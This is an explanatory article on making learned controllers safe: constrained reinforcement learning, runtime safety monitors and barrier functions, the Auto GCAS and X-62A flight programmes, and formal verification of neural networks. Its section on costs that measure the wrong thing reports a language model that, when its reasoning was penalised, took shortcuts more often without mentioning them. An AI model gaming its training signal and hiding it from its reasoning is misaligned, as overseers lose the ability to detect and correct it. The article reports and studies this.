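SB-TRPO offers the best compromise in this comparison. CPO was safer on Point Goal, but its negative reward means that it made practically no progress on the task. The Lagrangian methods have particular difficulty with a cost limit of zero. The cost can never be below that limit, so λ can rise but never fall, and the result depends heavily on λ's starting value.

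None of the methods is close to safe on the harder task. With SB-TRPO, nearly a third of Point Goal episodes included a violation, even though the limit was zero. Wagner and colleagues suspect that violations are too rare and the estimates too noisy for any of these methods to learn to avoid every violation. They recommend adding safeguards during operation, such as a safety monitor.

Results look better under the usual cost limit of 25. Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine tasks, and its average cost stayed under the limit on all of them. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on four tasks, two of them only slightly. CSPO also earned a higher reward than PPO-Lagrangian on a version of Point Goal, 23.8 against 21.8. However, CSPO did not have the highest reward on every task, and Belouadah and colleagues chose one of its settings separately for walking and navigation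 tasks.

On the four navigation tasks, CSPO's average cost was between 23.4 and 24.4, just under the limit. When taking more risk brings more reward, the best policy within the limit uses nearly all the risk it is allowed. Similarly, when Wagner and colleagues raised the limit for the older methods from 0 to 15, these methods became much less safe on the easier tasks but earned little extra reward.

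SGPC keeps costs further below the limit. Liu and colleagues combined it with two existing Lagrangian methods, SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag, and tested the combinations on eight tasks. With a limit of 25, their average costs were below the limit on every task. On a simulated walking robot, the SAC version had a cost of 1.5 and a reward of 2,831, while SAC-Lag alone had a cost of 27.1 and a reward of 921. When they lowered the limit to 5, TD3-Lag had an average cost of 390 on a hopping robot, and the SGPC version had an average cost of 0.47.

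Yet some individual episodes went over the cost limit of 25. On the navigation task SafePointButton1, the SAC version of SGPC had an average cost of 14.4 with a standard deviation of 19.6 across its test episodes. Numbers between 0 and 25 can't have a standard deviation above 12.5, so some episodes must have had a cost above 25. The method's design allows this because the limit applies to the average, so a buyer can't treat it as a limit for every trip.

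### Learning without accidents

These experiments took place in simulation, where a robot can hit something thousands of times without harm. On a real robot, violations during training matter too. The delivery robot trained with the Lagrangian method spent its first eight rounds far above the limit, and the algorithm raises the penalty only in response to such violations.

A better algorithm can't remove this problem entirely. Until the robot has crossed the corner fast, its records will look the same whether a fast crossing carries a risk of 0.02 per cent or 20 per cent. If it can learn only from experience, it has to try a fast crossing to find out. More generally, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify any policy as safe without prior knowledge of how the system behaves. That knowledge can come from a simulator,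 from earlier data or from a policy already known to be safe.

The SBSRL method uses a model that predicts how the machine will move and a bound on how wrong that model can be. It also needs at least one policy that would be safe under every model within this bound. The algorithm samples a set of models that fit what is known. It then looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost stays below the limit, with a margin, in every sampled model. After each run, it uses the new data to narrow down the models, which usually makes more policies acceptable.

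Checking every model matters because the average risk can meet the limit even when one model predicts a much higher risk. Suppose five models put the risk of a manoeuvre at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.5 per cent. The average is 0.5 per cent, which just meets the delivery robot's limit, but if the fifth model is right, the true risk is three times the limit. In two simulated balancing tasks, SBSRL stayed within its limit throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model did not.

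If a policy is always cautious, training may never reveal that a faster route is also safe. SBSRL therefore requires each run to pass through situations where the model is uncertain enough to learn something. Exploration ends when no safe policy can still meet this requirement.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy that is assumed to be safe. Its method, SOOPER, lets a new policy act as long as the cautious one could still take over in time to keep the total cost within a limit. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the new policy took that action and the cautious policy then took over. With a limit of 25, a cost so far of 12 and an estimate of 10, the new policy may act. If the estimate is 14, the cautious policy takes over instead, much as a safety monitor would. Discounting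 makes the actual sum slightly more complicated.

The new policy trains on a model learned from the recorded runs. In this model, an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have to step in, and the new policy receives only a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have received from that point. The new policy therefore scores better if it finds a route that is both safe and faster.

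Both teams tested their methods on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind tyres, making 60 control decisions a second. SOOPER began with a policy from a simulator. It roughly doubled that policy's reward and met the safety limit throughout training in tests with five random seeds. SBSRL began with recorded drives and also improved on its starting policy while staying within the limit. A version that used only an average cost estimate had higher costs.

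These results are encouraging for real hardware, but the guarantees hold only with high probability, and only if the assumptions about the model's errors are correct. They would not apply if the car met a patch of ice that no sampled model allowed for. The proof for SBSRL also covers a particular kind of statistical model, whereas the race car used a group of neural networks. The proof may also require a very large number of samples.

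Both guarantees also limit the expected cost over a whole run, not the risk at each moment. In the SBSRL trial, the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the obstacle, so the car could touch a tyre and still meet the limit. Both methods also learn in separate runs and need someone to reset the car after each one. Both teams leave learning without resets and limits on particular states to future work.

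### When the cost measures the wrong thing

All of these methods lower whatever the cost function measures. Suppose the delivery robot uses its own laser scanner to count near-collisions. A policy that turned the scanner away from the corner would reduce the measured cost to zero without making anyone safer.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes something similar in a language model at Google. A penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, which are solutions that score well without properly doing the task, but it accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, the model's use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

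Features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 per cent more common during the original run, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If these features track the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, although the original run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

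Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same caution applies to driving models that state their reasons. A penalty on sentences about passing a stopped school bus might remove the sentences without changing the driving, and engineers would lose a warning sign. A penalty based on the car's recorded position relative to the bus would at least apply to the driving itself.

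## Can a separate safety monitor prevent violations?

A safety monitor checks each command, whereas constrained training usually limits violations only on average. The learned policy proposes a command, and the monitor, a simpler component, works out whether carrying it out could break a safety requirement. If it could, the monitor replaces the command, usually with one from a hand-written backup controller.

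This arrangement doesn't require anyone to read the learned rules. The network may contain a rule as bad as the one about asthma, but the machine won't act on it if the monitor recognises the danger in time. The safety argument depends on the monitor and the backup controller, which can be simple enough for engineers to check by conventional methods.

The automation at the Darmstadt heating plant intervenes only after the tank has left its permitted temperature range. That may be enough for a tank of water, which warms and cools gradually, but a vehicle needs a monitor that acts while there is still room to stop.

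### Limits inside the controller and outside it

Alexander and colleagues describe two ways to keep an adaptive flight controller within safe bounds. Engineers can build the bounds into the controller and show that it never leaves them. Or they can add a monitor that detects when the aircraft isn't moving as intended and changes the commands to the actuators, which move the control surfaces. With the second approach, most of the evidence concerns the monitor.

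The simplest bounds apply to single actuators. Some airliners already limit how fast an actuator moves or how long it can run at full speed. The York researchers warn that such limits could remove the benefit of adaptation. Suppose an intact aircraft needs 5 degrees of movement from a control surface to stay level, and its designers cap the movement at 20. After losing part of a wing, it might need 25 degrees. The adaptive controller could learn to command 25, but the cap would block the command and the aircraft would roll over.

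They therefore want limits on the motion of the whole aircraft. For example, a limit on bank angle would allow the 25-degree command because it keeps the wings level. Designers could also keep the actuator limits if the aircraft-level limit can override them, but Alexander and colleagues expect such a hierarchy to be hard to design. They also leave open how well a monitor could determine the aircraft's trajectory. A monitor with enough authority to save the aircraft could also crash it, which could make certification harder. They suggest that, if it does, building the bounds into the controller may be better.

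### A monitor for one robot

Suppose a warehouse robot is driving towards a stack of boxes at 4 metres per second and can brake at 2 m/s². At speed v, with reaction time t and braking a, it needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. If half a second passes before the brakes take effect, the robot covers 2 metres in that time and another 4 while braking. The monitor must therefore act when the boxes are 6 metres away. It doesn't matter why the policy wants to keep going.

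On a wet floor, the robot might brake at only 1 m/s². Its braking distance would then double to 8 metres, so the monitor would have to act at 10 metres. If the monitor can't detect whether the floor is wet, it must either act at 10 metres on dry floors too or make the robot approach more slowly. At 3 metres per second, the robot can stop within 6 metres even on a wet floor.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, distinguish the states that break no constraint from a smaller safe set, in which the system can also avoid breaking one later. A robot that is 3 metres from the boxes and moving at 4 metres per second is outside the safe set, because it has not hit anything yet but is certain to. A monitor has to keep the system inside the safe set.

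Engineers can define that set in advance with a formula, as for the robot, or the monitor can work it out during operation. Hamilton and colleagues used the second approach for a pendulum that had to stay within one radian (57 degrees) of upright. At each step, their monitor simulated the proposed command for 0.05 seconds, followed by up to 100 steps under the backup controller. If the simulated pendulum left the permitted range, the backup took over immediately. A formula is usually faster to evaluate, but for a complicated machine it is hard to find one that isn't too cautious.

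### Smaller corrections

The robot's monitor does nothing until 6 metres and then brakes hard. A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. For the robot on a dry floor, this function could be the spare distance

h = d − 0.5v − v²/4

where d is the distance to the boxes. The monitor requires that h shrink no faster than a rate proportional to h itself. With a factor of 1 per second, a robot with 4 metres to spare may lose at most 4 metres of it per second, and a robot with nothing to spare may lose none.

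At 10 metres and 4 metres per second, h is 4. Holding that speed reduces h by 4 metres per second, so the robot may continue but not accelerate. At 8 metres, h is 2 and the robot must brake at 0.8 m/s² or harder. At 6 metres, h is zero and it must brake at 1.6 m/s² or harder. The monitor chooses the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed. If the policy is already braking at 1 m/s² at 8 metres, the monitor changes nothing.

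A system that starts with h at or above zero will then keep it there, provided that the model of its motion is right and the actuators can always deliver what the condition requires. The robot's brakes can always do so, because the condition requires slightly less than 2 m/s² at the edge of the safe set. Finding a suitable h is much harder for an aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) addresses this by predicting where a backup manoeuvre would take the aircraft. The filter permits a command only if that manoeuvre would still end in a known safe state without breaking a limit on the way.

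A predictive safety filter makes a new plan at every step. It searches for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposed command, breaks no constraint and ends in a state known to be safe. If it finds none, it carries out the rest of the last plan that worked. The filter needs a model of the machine, a bound on the model's errors and enough computing power to run this search many times a second, but it can find escapes that a braking rule would miss. For example, a robot only 5 metres from the boxes may still be able to keep moving safely by turning into a free aisle on the left.

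Other requirements concern the order of events or a choice between distinct actions. For these, Alshiekh and colleagues proposed in 2018 to compute a shield from a rule in temporal logic and a simplified, finite-state model of how the surroundings can respond to each action. The algorithm treats the problem as a game between the system and its surroundings, and finds every state from which the system can keep the rule forever, however the surroundings respond. The shield blocks any action that could lead out of these states.

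For example, suppose the robot must never run out of power away from its charger, and each step uses one unit of charge. A robot with 7 units left, 6 steps from the charger, must not step further away, because it would then be 7 steps away with 6 units. If a door on the route might be closed, the shield must also count the detour. The guarantee covers every sequence of events in the model, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of things the model describes. Hamilton and colleagues chose monitors that check commands one at a time partly because they scale better.

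Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, applies the stopping-distance reasoning to cars. A following car must be able to stop in time even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. Suppose both are travelling at 20 m/s, the front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car reacts after one second and brakes at 4 m/s². The front car needs 25 metres to stop and the rear car needs 70, so the gap must be at least 45 metres. The full rule also allows for the rear car speeding up during its reaction time, which makes the required gap longer.

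### Pulling up at the last moment

The best evidence that a monitor can work comes from a system that checks human pilots. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually compares an aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is likely, it first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then hands back control. It works without an explanation of why the pilot is flying towards the ground, just as a monitor for a neural network doesn't need an explanation of the network's decisions.

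Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists its three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm: the system must not lose control of the aircraft or exceed its limits or the pilot's.
2. Do not interfere: the system must leave the pilot free to fly low, fight and keep close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Ranking collision prevention last makes sense because pilots can override the system, and they would have good reason to if it kept pulling up during low-level training. This order also explains why the manoeuvre begins at the last instant, as Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes.

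Testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure before the system entered service in 2014. By the usual statistical rule, this record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560. That limit applies only to conditions like those in the tests.

Lockheed Martin's latest count, from 2 December 2026, is that the anti-crash system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The count depends on judgements about what would have happened without the system. For example, two pilots who passed out over Nevada in 2020 woke during the automatic pull-up and helped with it. According to Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*, the Air Force Safety Center said that their own actions would have come too late.

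The Safety Center also credits the system with saving three F-22s, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one of these saves, according to EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded a warning and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. Still, the record is convincing enough that the US Navy is about to install the system on two types of its own jets, as Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026.

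Auto GCAS has an unusually easy problem, however. The ground doesn't move, its shape is on a map, and there is nearly always free air above it. A car's monitor has to avoid obstacles that move and change course unpredictably, and an emergency stop on a motorway can itself cause a crash.

### Learned pilots

The Air Force has used the same division of labour to fly learned policies on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. Learned policies first flew it in December 2022, on 12 flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory quotes an official who credits the aircraft's "safety trip system" with letting engineers change a policy and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness problems. When the protection does not depend on the policy, engineers can change the policy without redoing the whole safety argument, which is a large practical advantage.

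In 2023 a learned pilot flew the X-62A in dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The programme included 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the learned pilot, but *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

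That is encouraging, but 21 flights is a small sample. Even if all of them had included a dogfight, and the pilots needed the switch on one flight in ten on average, there would be an 11 per cent chance that they wouldn't use it in 21 flights. The safety pilots also make it hard to judge how well the automatic protection would work alone.

Engineers tested a monitor more directly on the X-62A in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights in which control barrier functions smoothly blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The system passed all 14 planned tests, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. A human gave the commands in these flights, whereas the 2024 collision-avoidance study combined a similar filter with a neural network, but only in simulation.

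Testing has since moved closer to the full combination. In April 2026 the X-62A flew with enhanced safety rules meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 interceptions of a real aircraft in which the learned pilot relied on live infrared data instead of simulated targets. By July, an AI agent had begun flying another F-16, again with a pilot on board who can take over, according to Taylor's *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* (2026).

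The aviation standard ASTM F3269 allows an aircraft to contain a complex function that engineers can't assure by conventional methods, provided that they can assure the monitor and recovery functions that keep the aircraft's behaviour within bounds. A manufacturer can therefore argue for a learned controller without proving anything about its rules, but still has to show that the monitor is adequate.

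### Wrong inputs and missing escapes

A monitor is only as reliable as its inputs. If the robot's sensor reads 6 metres when the boxes are 5 metres away, the robot has only 3 metres left to brake after its reaction time and hits them at 2 metres per second. A monitor that relied on the remote agent's wrong answer in Austin would have let the car pass the school bus. If the monitor and the policy use the same camera, a single camera error can make both fail.

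Auto GCAS has this weakness too, because it takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and can't act if that computer fails. After a Taiwanese F-16V without the system crashed into the sea in January 2026, many people asked whether Auto GCAS would have saved the pilot. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against assuming so, given this dependence on the mission computer.

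The monitor may also have no safe action to switch to. If a person steps out from behind a shelf 5 metres in front of the robot, it will hit them at 2 metres per second even if it brakes at once. The guarantees above apply only to a system that starts in the safe set, and the person's appearance puts the robot outside that set. The child in Santa Monica similarly appeared from behind a parked SUV.

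The only remedy is for the robot to slow down earlier, treating every hidden space as if someone might step out of it. If the end of a shelf is 2 metres ahead, the robot may pass it at no more than 2 metres per second. But a monitor enforces only the constraints engineers gave it, so they have to think of hidden people and write that rule first.

Even a constraint they did think of may have a gap. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking task, one spacecraft has to come within 20 metres of another at less than 0.2 metres per second, and arriving any faster counts as a crash. Their monitor enforces a speed limit that falls with distance:

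maximum speed = 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

At 20 metres, this limit allows a speed of 0.241 metres per second, so a spacecraft could obey it all the way and still crash by the task's definition.

Engineers look for such gaps with a hazard analysis of the whole arrangement. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) did this for a hypothetical test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with another, while a monitor prevents collisions and keeps the network's aircraft inside a boundary. The plan includes testing the monitor with a scripted controller as well as with the network, which makes sense because a script can be written to fly towards the limits. A human safety pilot is also ready to take over. But the plan requires protection only when the leading aircraft's behaviour is "reasonable", which someone has to define.

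Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer a template for the safety case of a monitored system. It has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and the system's behaviour. For the robot, these could check that the floor is dry, that the distance sensor works and that the next command leaves room to stop. Engineers using the template also write down defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and answer each one.

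### When the machine changes

A monitor's model can become inaccurate after delivery. If the monitor is set for a dry floor and the floor is wet, the robot begins to react 6 metres from the boxes, has 4 metres left when the brakes take hold, and hits the boxes at 2.8 metres per second, having lost only half of its kinetic energy. Worn brakes or a heavier load could have the same effect.

Designers can set the threshold for the worst case, which here means acting at 10 metres, or let the monitor update its model. Suppose the robot measures its deceleration each time it brakes and gets values between 1.4 and 1.8 m/s². Based on the lower figure, the monitor must act at 7.7 metres. This is less restrictive than 10 metres and still safe if deceleration stays at or above 1.4 m/s², but a puddle in the next aisle could reduce it below that.

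The model can also be too simple from the start. The collision-avoidance study designed its filter with a simplified aircraft model, then tested it on a more detailed model of the X-62A that was based on flight-test data and included time delays. This helps check whether the protection still works when the models differ, but a guarantee proved for the simple model may not hold for the detailed one.

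Damage in flight is harder still, because it changes the model suddenly and, as Alexander and colleagues point out, sensors generally can't detect it directly. The system has to infer it from the way the aircraft responds. If the system infers damage too late, the aircraft may already be out of control, and if it is too sensitive, it may switch to an emergency mode on a healthy aircraft.

They also consider the reverse arrangement, in which a conventional controller handles normal flight and an adaptive monitor takes over when something goes wrong. This puts adaptation where it is most useful. But the safety argument would then depend on a monitor that contains learned rules, so engineers would need another way to assure those rules.

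### Policies that depend on the monitor

A monitor that is active during training can also change what a policy learns. If a robot always proposes to drive into the boxes, the monitor will stop it safely every time. Unless the algorithm penalises these interventions, the robot still receives the reward for stopping, so training gives it no incentive to learn to brake.

Hamilton and colleagues tested how often this happens. They trained 880 policies on the pendulum and on docking in two and three dimensions, using two learning algorithms and four kinds of monitor. Some policies trained without a monitor, with or without a penalty for violations. Others trained with a monitor, either alone, with a penalty for each intervention, or with the monitor's command recorded in place of the policy's own. They repeated the training for each combination with ten random seeds, and ran every finished policy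 100 times, with the monitor on and off.

The table shows the share of successful runs for one learning algorithm, PPO, and a monitor that predicts the backup controller's path.

| Task | Training | Monitor on | Monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Monitor | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Monitor and penalty | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | Monitor | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Monitor and penalty | 73% | 46% |
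| Docking, 3D | Monitor | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Monitor and penalty | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, policies trained with a monitor clearly came to depend on it. Penalizing interventions reduced this dependence but did not remove it. The pendulum policies showed no dependence, and in three-dimensional docking, policies trained with the penalty did as well without the monitor as with it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a monitor always carries this risk, and that which policies are affected depends on the random seed.

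The most reliable policies in their tests had trained without a monitor but with a penalty for violations. That is possible in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. If training has to be safe, they recommend a monitor with a penalty for each intervention. They also found that policies learned better with a monitor that switches to a backup at the last moment than with one that makes small corrections early, probably because the policy could try more varied actions. Engineers can train with one kind of monitor, or none, and install another afterwards.

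*Learning When to Act* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about monitors in training. In this study, a policy chooses each command and how long to wait before the next one. Removing the monitor and its penalty made control worse. On a simulated quadrotor, the average wait fell from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds, and a measure of how far the aircraft strayed tripled. The experiment removed both at once, so it does not show which mattered. It also does not show whether the policies depended on the monitor, since a dependent policy would also do worse without it.

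In a variant with a fixed waiting time, the monitor overrode the pendulum policy on 80.6 per cent of steps. The conventional controller was running the pendulum most of the time, so a score for the whole system would be a poor measure of the learned policy. Manufacturers should therefore count the monitor's interventions as well as violations.

A policy's dependence on the monitor also undermines the common safety argument that the two are separate lines of defence. Suppose the monitor is out of action on 100 of every 100,000 runs. A docking policy that fails 8 per cent of the time on its own would fail on about 8 of those 100 runs. The two-dimensional policies trained with a monitor and no penalty failed 66 per cent of the time on their own, so they would fail on about 66. Both kinds of policy could look equally good with the monitor on, and only a test with it off would distinguish them.

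## Can it be proved that learned rules never break a requirement?

A test with the monitor switched off shows how a policy behaves in the runs engineers try. For some networks, a computer can also prove that no input in a stated range leads to a forbidden output. The proof covers inputs in that range that nobody thought to test, and it doesn't require anyone to read the network's rules.

### What a verifier takes in and returns

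A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a range for each input and a property that the output must have. It returns a proof that the property holds for all inputs in those ranges, or a counterexample, which is an input in those ranges that breaks the property. It may run out of time before finding either.

Most of the networks that verifiers handle use an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Take an invented network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1:

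output = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The requirement is that the output is never negative.

The quickest method is to work out the range of each part separately. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1. These ranges allow an output as low as 0 − 1 = −1, so this method can't prove that the requirement holds. The output never gets that low, because the second ReLU is 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and the first ReLU is then 2. Working out the ranges separately ignores this connection between the two ReLUs.

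Splitting the problem into two cases restores it. If x₁ is at least x₂, neither expression in brackets is negative, so the ReLUs change nothing and the output is (2x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁, which is never negative. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, the second ReLU is zero and the output equals the first ReLU, which can't be negative. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement always holds. If the requirement had been an output of at least 0.1, the verifier could have returned the counterexample x₁ = x₂ = 0, where the output is 0.

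### Why the cases multiply

Each ReLU can be in one of two states, so adding one can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. Decision trees are easier to verify, because each path through the tree is already a separate case.

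Verifiers avoid most of the cases by computing better bounds before they split. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, encloses each ReLU between straight lines. In the example, ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) is never less than half of 2x₁ − x₂. And because x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is never more than half of x₁ − x₂ + 1. Therefore

output ≥ (2x₁ − x₂)/2 − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ − 1)/2

The output can't be lower than −0.5. This bound is better than −1 because the lines preserve the connection between the two parts, so x₂ cancels out. It still doesn't prove the requirement, so the tool splits on whether x₁ − x₂ is negative, computes new lines for each case, and adjusts their slopes to get the best bound. If x₁ is at least x₂, a slope of 1 instead of one half gives output ≥ x₁, which proves the requirement in that case.

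In a large network, one split also narrows the ranges of later neurons, leaving many of them with only one possible state. Katz and colleagues often needed to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs before the bounds fixed the state of all the others.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

In 2007, Alexander and colleagues judged that formal proof did not look like an attractive strategy for adaptive systems. There was little established work on it, and they thought it would be hard to build formal models that matched both the system and its environment. They preferred to rely on evidence about the product itself and on safety monitors.

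Ten years later, Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a verifier that made part of this objection obsolete because it works directly on the network's weights. They tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that gives unmanned aircraft turning advice to avoid collisions. ACAS Xu's developers had first stored this advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, computed by weighing collisions against unnecessary alerts. The prototype replaced the table with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes.

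Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, while earlier dedicated verifiers had handled only about 20 neurons. The network receives the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn. The aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score. Engineers had tested a previous system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the tested points.

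Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Two of them require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, and Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks it tested. Another limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours in total and timed out on four others.

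The eighth property requires that when the aircraft are far apart vertically and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network either repeats that advisory or reports no conflict. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. The developers had seen the same kind of discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

Not every violation was a fault, however. The second property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks were designed to favour the previous advisory. The property was wrong, and a verifier can only check the property that engineers write down.

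Reluplex ran out of time on the seventh property, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. The property is false, and in 2026 α,β-CROWN found a violation in 0.37 seconds. It took 0.32 seconds to find the violation that had taken Reluplex 11 hours, although part of that improvement comes from faster hardware.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Those times come from an annual competition in which the organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of the problems, with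 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 92 per cent.

The table shows the winner's results on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power systems | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognising indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
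| Reading traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine whether a proof succeeds. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which are about a hundredth the size of VGG16. Even VGG16 is small compared with the driving model Alpamayo 1.5, which has about 70 times as many weights.

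The properties checked for image networks are also much weaker than those for ACAS Xu. They usually concern tiny changes to one picture. In the indoor benchmark, for example, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The proof shows that the network's answer stays the same under these changes, but it doesn't cover the view from a metre to the left.

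Proofs are harder to obtain for larger input changes, even with networks trained to make proofs easier. One such network correctly classified 84 per cent of a standard set of small pictures. For 66 per cent of the set, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, classified 57 per cent correctly, and 35 per cent could be proved to stay correct under changes of that size.

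Verifiers can also be wrong. The judges rejected one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from a tool called NeuralSAT. A false proof is worse than no answer, because engineers may stop looking for the fault. Ladner and colleagues therefore want verifiers to eventually supply proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds every result, so a proved property can still fail by a tiny amount in practice. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 properties, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and two other tools each found violations of 17, so at least one property counted as both proved and violated. The rules allow this if a counterexample breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Engineers can guard against rounding errors by proving a slightly stricter property than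 they need.

### From one decision to a whole journey

The ACAS Xu proofs cover one piece of advice at a time. They don't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because each turn changes the network's next inputs. To prove that it will, a verifier also needs a model of how the aircraft moves. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's commands for that set, computes every state the aircraft could reach by the next step, and repeats.

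Small errors in the bounds can grow at every step. Suppose a car is up to 1 metre off the centre of its lane, and its controller corrects half of the error at each step. After ten steps, the car is within a millimetre of the centre. But if the verifier computes a range of −1 to 1 for the error and −0.5 to 0.5 for the correction, and treats the two as independent, its bounds allow the car to be 1.5 metres off after one step and 58 metres off after ten. Verifiers for whole systems are therefore designed to track how each command depends on the state.

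Each year, researchers compare such tools on shared problems. In the latest comparison, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. No controller had more than about a thousand neurons, and the set of solved problems had hardly changed since the previous year.

One benchmark is a system related to ACAS Xu that advises a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another aircraft and is descending towards it. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. If the pilot always responds to the advice with medium force, the tools can prove that the aircraft stay far enough apart for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, but find violations at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the permitted response that brings the aircraft closest together,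 only the slowest descent is safe.

Such a violation may be unavoidable whatever the network advises. At 28.5 feet per second, even the hardest pull-up in the benchmark leaves only 93 to 97 feet between the aircraft after two seconds. The aircraft started outside the safe set, so no advisory could have met the requirement.

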